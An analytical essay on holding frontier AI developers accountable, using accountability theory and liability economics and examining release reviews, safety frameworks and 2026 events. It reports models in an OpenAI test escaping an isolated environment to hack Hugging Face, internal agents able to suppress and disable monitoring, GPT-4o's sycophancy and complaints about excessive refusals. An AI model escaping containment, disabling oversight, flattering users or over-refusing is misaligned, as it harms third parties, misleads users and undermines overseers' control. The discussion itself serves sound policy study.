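# Holding AI Developers Accountable for the Safety of the Products They Sell

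## What it means to hold an AI company to account

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train, study and sell artificial intelligence models. Businesses pay to build the models into their own services, and the public uses them through apps such as ChatGPT. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. When one of these models hurts someone, or could, the company behind it may have to answer to a customer, a court, a regulator, a state attorney general (the chief legal officer of a US state) or its own shareholders. Each can ask for different things and has different ways to press for them, but some of the people at risk have no way to press for anything.

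### Explaining, judging and facing consequences

In political speech, "accountability" can mean almost anything good, from honesty to competent management. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defined it much more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about European Union institutions. In his definition, an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, meaning a person or body such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

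Scholars disagreed about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability, and some thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens thought that the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely handing over information, even if the forum never uses the sanction. The sanction can be informal, such as bad publicity, and it can come from someone other than the forum, as when an auditor exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Bovens was writing about public bodies, but the definition applies just as well to companies.

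A hypothetical case shows why publishing information is not enough to make a company accountable. Larch, a software company, sells a model that answers medical questions. At launch it posts a 150-page safety report, which states on page 93 that the model recommended a dangerous dose in one of every 400 test conversations. A doctor reads this and writes to ask why Larch released the model anyway. Larch doesn't reply, and nothing obliges it to. Although it has disclosed the risk, it is not accountable to anyone. Now suppose a hospital signs a contract under which Larch must explain any dangerous result within ten days, and the hospital may stop paying if the explanation is poor. This makes Larch accountable to the hospital without any change to the report, but the doctor still has no right to an answer.

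A forum with the right to demand answers may still get little of what it asks for. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which applies Bovens's model to people who challenge AI systems, describes companies and agencies that comply, negotiate a partial change, deflect responsibility or refuse outright.

Finding the right actor to hold accountable can also be hard. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that an outsider cannot work out who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Courts usually deal with this by holding the organisation itself responsible. AI adds another candidate for blame, the model. But a model has no money to lose and no concept of punishment, so, as *No One to Blame* (2026) argues, an attempt to hold it accountable can never be complete. In practice, the actor has to be a company or a person, even when news reports describe an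 AI system as having acted on its own.

### One model, from experiment to product

Holding an AI company to account involves four kinds of party. The developer trains the model and decides whether to release it. A deployer is a business that builds the model into its own service or operations. Users ask the model questions or give it tasks. A third party is anyone harmed by an AI product who neither used it nor agreed to its terms. As a model moves towards the market, the parties exposed to harm change, and so do the parties the developer is accountable to.

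A research experiment with no customers can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model in a supposedly isolated environment. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, another AI company (City & State PA, 2026). Hugging Face was a third party in the break-in, whatever other dealings it had with OpenAI. Public bodies were the first to demand an explanation. A coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and California went to court in November.

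Next, the developer's own staff use the model. Outsiders are still at risk, and so are the company's own safeguards. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its internally deployed agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. At this stage, only the company's managers and board have a routine right to ask questions.

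Sales often begin with an API, a connection through which another company's software sends requests to the model for a fee. That company then has a contract it can hold the developer to. If the developer also offers a consumer app, it is the deployer too and deals directly with millions of users, including children. Boone reports that by November 2026 at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging among other things that it harms children and gives dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

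The last step is the customer's product. For example, a clinic might buy a scheduling assistant that a software firm built on a developer's model. A patient whom the assistant misdirects may never have heard of the developer. The clinic has a duty to manage the risk but may know little about it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: companies keep what they know to themselves, probably to protect trade secrets; a company may not realise that it has created a risk; and some risks arise only when several companies' components interact. System prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's input, are one example. Each firm in the chain can add its own and sees only what it added, according to *Position is Power* (2025). An investigator who asks any one firm why the assistant misbehaved may therefore learn very little, even if the firm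 answers honestly.

Legislators have begun to divide the responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that under the EU's AI Act, a business that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system takes on the duties of its provider.

### Research and sales under one roof

Carmakers also test their own products, but research and sales overlap unusually closely at AI companies. Researchers are still studying frontier models when they go on sale, and the people best able to judge whether a strange test result matters are often colleagues of those who want to launch. An early release also brings in money. Bovens describes middle managers in a hierarchy as both actor and forum, because they answer to those above them and question those below. Safety reviewers inside an AI company are in a similar position, because they judge a launch and report to the executives who want it.

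The Hugging Face break-in also shows that some models can do damage during testing, so rules that apply only once a product is on sale come too late for them.

Research organisations also tend to have missions, which can be mistaken for legal duties to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose charter names a public purpose, in this case to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form gives the board "legal latitude" to weigh more than profit. Section 365 of the Delaware Code (2024) also requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. But section 367 of the Delaware Code (2023) restricts who can sue over that balance. The plaintiffs must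 own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million where that is less. Someone injured by the company's model cannot use this provision unless they are also a large shareholder, so the forum for the mission, in Bovens's terms, is a group of investors.

### Before the harm and after it

A government can tell a company what to do before anything goes wrong, or make it pay for harm afterwards. According to Bovens, an order or a licence condition controls a company's conduct, but it involves accountability only if the company must also explain itself to someone who can judge it. Accountability concerns past conduct, but it also has effects in advance, since people who expect to face questions tend to prepare for them.

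Lawyers use a few basic tools to hold a company to account. Under negligence law, a company must pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it must pay whether or not it was careless, although in product cases the injured person still has to show a defect. A civil penalty is money paid to the state for breaking a law, separate from any compensation. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. California is seeking an injunction against OpenAI, as well as the profits from the practices the state objects to.

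The economist Steven Shavell compares negligence and strict liability in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm if it happens (say, $50 million for a hypothetical accident caused by a release). Society does best when *x* + *p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible.

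| Spending on testing | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $5 million | $5 million |
| $1 million | 4% | $2 million | $3 million |
| $3 million | 3% | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |

The best choice is to spend $1 million on testing. Under strict liability the company makes that choice because it bears the total cost. Under negligence it makes the same choice, provided the court sets reasonable care at $1 million of testing, because it then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. The two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to release the product at all. A careful company faces a cost of $1 million under negligence and $3 million under strict liability. If the release would earn $2 million before those costs, the company goes ahead under negligence, even though the full cost exceeds the earnings, but not under strict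 liability.

Under negligence, judges also have to determine how much testing the company should have done and how much it did, whereas under strict liability in Shavell's simple form, they only have to measure the harm. For a frontier model, much of the evidence about testing is in the developer's own files.

Shavell sees a use for fines on top of damages. Courts tend to base damages for a death on lost earnings, so damages are low when a child or an old person dies. A fine can make the company pay more without changing what the family receives.

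### When to regulate and when to rely on lawsuits

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (working paper 1983, journal article 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability usually has an advantage over regulation because a company tends to understand its own product better than an official does. If the company expects to pay for accidents, it has a reason to use what it knows. A regulator who cannot tell one company's risks from another's has to set a single standard, which will be too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the rest. This advantage is smaller with frontier AI because developers themselves are often unsure what a new model will do. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*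 (2026) argues that even sophisticated checks before release cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only in real use, and that governments should therefore focus more on remedies after harm occurs.

A company's limited ability to pay and a low chance of being sued both favour regulation, because the company will not take full account of a loss that exceeds its assets or that nobody will trace back to it. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) makes a similar case for regulating AI in advance, because AI's harms can go unnoticed, resist measurement or stay latent for years. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite argument in *Unbounded Harms*, which is about harms that regulators cannot foresee, since the same model can also cause harms that its victims cannot see.

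The running costs of courts and regulation depend on the kind of harm. Courts cost little until something happens, so they are a cheap way to handle rare accidents. If a product slightly harms millions of people, measuring the harm one victim at a time can cost more than regulating the product.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) adds two of these problems to the formula. A company with assets *y*, facing a probability *q* that anyone sues, minimises *x* + *p(x)q*·min(*h*, *y*). If the company in the $50 million accident example has $20 million in assets and an even chance of escaping a suit, it would pay $10 million on average after an accident. Its expected total cost is then $1 million without testing and $1.4 million with the $1 million of testing, so it skips the testing. With these figures, testing would still be worth its cost to the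 company if only one of the two problems were present.

Shavell recommends combining regulation and liability in most cases of this kind. A regulator sets a minimum standard, lower than it would need to be without liability, and the threat of liability pushes riskier companies to exceed it. This fails if lawsuits are so unlikely, or companies' assets so small, that liability adds no pressure, and then safety has to depend on regulation alone. Frontier AI looks like a strong case for the combination, because the harm from the worst accidents could exceed any developer's assets and officials know too little to write a standard that fits every model.

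Liability also limits what insurers can be expected to do, because an insurer has reason to press a developer about harms the developer might have to pay for and much less reason to care about other harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this limit explicit. The table below describes the main mechanisms in general terms; the details vary with the statute, the contract and the court.

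| Mechanism | Who can invoke it | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The developer's managers and board | Holding back a release |
| Contract | A customer or user who agreed to the terms | Damages, as far as the terms allow, and ending the contract |
| Injury suit | An injured person or their family | Damages, sometimes with a punitive sum added |
| EU product liability | A person injured by a defective product | Compensation without proof of carelessness |
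| Suit on behalf of the public | A government lawyer, such as a state attorney general | A court order to change practices, with surrender of profits or civil penalties |
| Statutory safety duties | The authority that the statute names | Usually a fine or civil penalty |
| Control of releases | A national government | Delaying or stopping a release |
| Outside scrutiny | Evaluators, journalists and employees who speak up | Publicity, which may prompt others to act |
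| Insurance | The insurer | Refusing cover |
| Investor pressure | Shareholders, with a minimum holding for some suits | Replacing directors, where their votes suffice |

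## How commercial pressure affects safety review before a release

A developer's own review is often the only check on a model before customers get it. The same company gives up sales until the review ends, and a competitor may launch in the meantime.

### From the first tests to the launch

A release review usually has six steps. Most of them appear in OpenAI's work on Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking skills that the company prepared for release in the summer of 2026.

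The company first tests what the model can do. OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so the company built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). New tests take time to write, so when a launch date is close, a team can reuse old tests or run them on an unfinished version of the model. Testers also sometimes train a copy of a model on specialised data to learn how dangerous a determined user could make it. This uses chips that could be serving customers.

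The next step is red-teaming, in which people or other models attack the new model to find ways to misuse it. Another week of testing might always reveal another weakness, so red-teaming has no natural end and is easy to cut short.

The company then adds mitigations, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running filters that block them. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its hacking safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company should test again after each fix, but a fixed launch date may not leave time. Mitigations can also annoy customers, who can switch to a rival's model if it refuses less. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. Anthropic revised its Fable and Mythos models after complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, according to Axios'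 *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Someone then has to record whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI uses a Capabilities Report to assess whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and a Safeguards Report to assess whether the protections are strong enough. Both inform the decision to deploy, according to The Decoder. A rival's release can change the judgment about acceptable risk even if the model stays the same, because several companies allow themselves to compare their model's risk with that of models already on the market.

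Managers then approve the launch or refuse to. By this point the company may have announced a date or made promises to customers, which makes it harder to refuse.

The last step is a staged launch with monitoring. OpenAI tries out ChatGPT updates on a small number of users first, and it planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. Each stage gives the company time to catch problems but postpones some revenue. Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring of training and test runs used roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs it monitored. It planned similar monitoring for Astra's customers.

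### When a rushed release pays

Suppose a company can launch now or finish its review first. Let *G* be what it gains by launching early, *p* the added chance of serious harm, *H* the size of that harm, *q* the share of the harm that the company ends up paying for, and *R* the custom and reputation it expects to lose. For a company that cares only about money, launching early pays when

*G* > *p* × *q* × *H* + *R*

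In Shavell's model, *q* is the chance that anyone sues. Here it covers everything that reduces what the company pays for harm, including victims who cannot prove their case, contracts that cap damages, and company assets too small to pay them.

Suppose an early launch earns the company an extra $10 million and adds a 2% chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage. Assume for now that *R* is zero. The expected harm is $20 million, twice the gain.

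| Share of harm the company pays (*q*) | Its expected bill | Its expected profit from launching early |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 million | $8 million |
| 25% | $5 million | $5 million |
| 50% | $10 million | Nothing |
| 100% | $20 million | A loss of $10 million |

The early launch causes net harm in every row, but it is profitable for the company until *q* reaches 50%. Damage to the company's reputation could change this, since at a *q* of 10%, waiting becomes the better choice once the company expects to lose more than $8 million in business. The example leaves out what users gain from having the model sooner. If that gain exceeded $10 million, the early launch would be worth the risk for society as a whole.

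Lawsuits, fines and insurance affect this calculation mostly by raising *q*, while competition from a rival affects *G*. If customers tend to stay with the first company they sign with, a month's delay can cost much more than a month's sales.

The company also has to estimate *p*, and it relies mainly on the review to do so. Shortening the review increases the risk and leaves the company less able to judge how large that risk is. Sales staff, meanwhile, can usually estimate *G* in figures.

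### Reviews in 2024 and 2025

By its own account, OpenAI overruled its testers in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company completed the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model's behaviour was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

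In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how the update passed review. The company had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release process included no test for it, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was bad for well-meaning ones. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, despite the testers' unease,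 and later described that decision as "the wrong call."

OpenAI's account mentions neither a deadline nor a rival, so it is weak evidence that the company rushed. But it suggests a less obvious way commercial interests can affect a review. Users' approval is closely tied to what the company sells, and the measure of that approval outweighed a warning that nobody could quantify. Outsiders could not distinguish this from an honest mistake about which evidence to trust, and a company that writes its own post-mortem also chooses what to leave out. OpenAI promised that such problems could block future launches, even if testers' judgment was the only evidence.

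A Financial Times report from the same month gives more direct evidence of time pressure. It relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had only days to evaluate o3, a newer and more powerful model. The sources linked the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. They also described less thorough tests. OpenAI had committed to training special versions of its models to check for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but had reportedly done so only with older, less capable models. It also sometimes tested a "checkpoint," an intermediate version of a model still in development. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final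 models and that automation had made testing more efficient.

The length of a review is a poor measure of its quality if software now does work that used to take people months. But automation doesn't explain why a company would leave out a whole type of test. A bigger problem is that the complaints may not be typical, because testers who think a review went well have little reason to call a journalist. Companies tend to publish post-mortems about failures the public has already noticed, while a launch delayed at reviewers' urging may leave no public trace. Leaks and post-mortems therefore can't establish how often commercial pressure overrides safety concerns, or whether a longer review would have found the problem.

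Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, make more specific allegations about the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch forward to May 13, one day before Google was due to present a new Gemini model. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The Raines attribute the one-week figure to press reports, so their complaint doesn't independently confirm it.

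The Raines base another allegation on OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-5. They say it shows that GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it over several turns of conversation. If they are right, an extra month of single-question tests would not have exposed the weakness. The review needed a multi-turn test, and lack of time is only one possible reason OpenAI didn't run one.

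A company can also launch first and publish its safety findings later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as a "preview" in March 2025. It posted a six-page model card, its version of a system card, three weeks later, and a longer report followed in late June. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that one AI governance expert called the short version "meager." Sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking a 2024 promise to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

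Because the report was late, people used the model for three weeks without the information they would need to judge Google's tests, though the delay doesn't show that the tests themselves were late or poor. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, so that Google could no longer postpone the report by calling the model a preview. OpenAI also cited a model's label that year, when it published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model."

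### Judging risk against a rival's model

Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. Some of these policies explicitly allow for competition. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of the organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to the risk their models add to what competitors' models already pose.

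One of the most explicit clauses allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When it announced the clause in April 2025, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic had a similar clause in its policy at the time and said it would also press for US regulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a line that made its adoption of safety measures depend partly on what others did, but kept a narrower provision about security.

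A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a criminal can get the same dangerous help from a rival's model, one company's safeguards prevent little harm, yet that company still bears their full cost. The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, since a determined attacker can pick the least protected model. It is weak for accidents, such as harmful medical advice, because users face the risks of whichever model they use.

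Suppose five companies each sell a model with an independent 1% chance per year of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is 4.9%. If one company weakens its safeguards and its own risk rises to 3%, the chance of at least one accident rises to 6.8%. The other four then weaken their safeguards too, but their risk rises only to 2.9%, so each is still slightly safer than the first. The chance of at least one accident is now 13.8%, about double what it was before the other four weakened their safeguards.

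OpenAI's third condition would forbid this if the company applied it correctly. Williams and colleagues explain that a developer would have to work out whether the rival's model is as capable, whether its safeguards are weaker, and whether relaxing its own safeguards would add to the total risk. Developers struggle to judge capability even in their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. Rivals also keep some of their safeguards confidential. A company that overrates a rival's model or underrates the rival's safeguards could wrongly relax its own, which would save it time and money.

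Williams and colleagues also worry about small increases in risk that each seem acceptable but add up. They point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

Competition can also lead a company to drop a commitment altogether. Anthropic had promised to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, citing what would happen if one developer paused and others did not, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* quotes the company's prediction that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to make hard safety decisions under competitive pressure.

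Developers have some reason to fear losing business to a less cautious rival. In early 2026, after a dispute over safety limits, the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns.

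### The August pause and the November warnings

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

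On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run of this type was still on hold. The company cited both Astra's test results and the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had played no part, and described "great cost and delays" to its research. It restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, but its safeguards were now good enough for release.

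OpenAI was at least partly following a written rule. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold until it could work out further protections. This is fairly good evidence that a published policy can change what a company does, even when the company is preparing to go public. But the main training pause lasted only two weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when the new safeguards were sufficient. It was also rewriting the framework at the time.

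Anthropic was also preparing to go public, but unlike OpenAI, it argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The disagreement alone doesn't show which company was right, since their models and safeguards differed. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. If he is right, *R* should include the cost of losing staff, and skilled researchers have some power over a launch even without a formal vote.

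A company can profit from a model without releasing it to customers. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic in August 2026 described an unreleased "Model 2" that it used heavily for coding and generating data but had no plans to sell. A safety review that starts only when a public launch approaches would miss such a model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release.

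Later that month, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. A researcher named Marks had said on leaving Anthropic in September that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that more senior employees were more worried (Fortune, 2026).

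OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal didn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

These accounts are good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies, but weaker evidence of how common the fears were, because the sources were anonymous and "many" is imprecise. They also mostly concern what executives might do, since the companies had not yet released the models that worried these employees.

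### When caution is good business

Caution can also be profitable. Williams and colleagues note that a company known for safety may find it easier to attract customers, partners and skilled staff, and that its reputation may suffer less after an accident. OpenAI had commercial as well as ethical reasons to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. Businesses that build a model into their own services want it to behave predictably, and they can switch to another developer if it doesn't.

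A staged release lets a developer be cautious while giving up less revenue. OpenAI limited Astra's most dangerous hacking skills to a few testers, so it could sell the rest of the model widely. In terms of the formula, it kept most of *G* while reducing *p*.

Revenue also pays for safety work. A research group with no product to sell would find it hard to fund monitoring that uses a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors, or to rebuild its systems so that a model can't break out of them. But revenue also pays for training more capable models, so more sales don't necessarily give a company more safety relative to its level of risk.

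Altman offered another defence of early release in a 2025 interview that the Raines quote in their complaint. He argued that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low. The GPT-4o update partly supports this, since two days of public use exposed a fault that the review had missed. But the users who exposed it had not agreed to be testers. The approach also depends on the first failures being small enough to reverse, which is hard to assume of a model that can break into well-protected systems.

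Customers are more likely to drop a product that harms them than one that harms other people. If a coding assistant keeps damaging a bank's software, the bank will probably stop paying for it. If the same model helps someone attack a hospital, the bank may never find out, or may not see it as a reason to switch. For harm to third parties, *R* can therefore be close to zero unless the incident attracts publicity. A company that expects to pay for little of the damage has few reasons to delay a release other than its own rules and the people who enforce them.

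## Company safety policies and boards

Most of those rules are in the developer's safety framework, which the developer writes, interprets and can rewrite. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons. Companies mostly handle everyday harms, such as bad medical advice, under other policies.

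### Thresholds, safeguards and who decides

A framework starts with thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to develop a new kind of weapon. The other two cover models that could sabotage the work people trust them with, and models that greatly speed up research, above all AI research.

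OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for the three areas OpenAI tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) still described this framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, though by August the company was rewriting it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) uses similar thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels.

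Each threshold comes with safeguards. At OpenAI, a High model needs adequate protections before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, which is why Astra's test results interrupted internal work as well as the launch. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The second list can be much more demanding. For a model that could help create new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to more kinds of use. For the industry, it recommends that even well-funded attackers be unlikely to get past the safeguards or to use a stolen copy of the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry list unilaterally.

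Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company has assessed its risks adequately and what it may train or release. They then report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. The decision needs approval from the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises the leadership, which makes the decision, and a board committee can review it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that company's framework, calls the framework's new governance section thin and criticises the company's reliance on internal judgment.

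In all three companies, executives are the first to judge their own compliance, and they can also help change the rules. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give outsiders advance notice or ask for comments.

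Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Frequent revision can be reasonable, because a test written for one generation of models may be useless for the next. Some changes also made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of its Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the overall danger from its models every three to six months. But a company under pressure can use the same revision process to loosen a rule.

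### What happens when a company crosses its own line

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much interpretation a written rule can need. The company crosses it if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier pace, with automation a plausible cause and further acceleration likely.

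Twice the pace means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At twice the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

On July 8, 2026, Anthropic revised the definition so that the threshold would not count as crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company said it wanted to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, which it admitted had been difficult to define. Its August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures.

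In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not, so this is not a clear case of a company denying the obvious. The result was 1.97 against a limit of 2, so small choices about measurement can determine whether the limit is crossed, and the company made most of those choices.

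On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic also redacted some of the forecasts that outsiders would need to check the decision.

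Crossing the threshold obliges Anthropic to explain more than before, but not to stop. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, do ambitious security research, and report on the results. If a Risk Report covers a model this capable and the public version omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version and publish an assessment, but the reviewer can't block anything.

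### The promise to pause

Anthropic withdrew a stricter promise to pause in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the company's policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, adds that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post also admits that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding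 itself.

METR's policy director, Chris Painter, warned in Time magazine that without a fixed point at which Anthropic had to stop, danger could build up gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and pausing is most expensive when rivals keep going. If Anthropic's promise lapses then, outsiders can't rely on it for much. Anthropic might still be right that pausing alone would do more harm than good, but in that case the original commitment was a mistake, and neither regulators nor customers should have treated it as a substitute for law.

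On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). No rule plainly required the pause. A month earlier, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The pause counts at least partly against that prediction, and it suggests that a company may make sacrifices that it won't commit to in advance.

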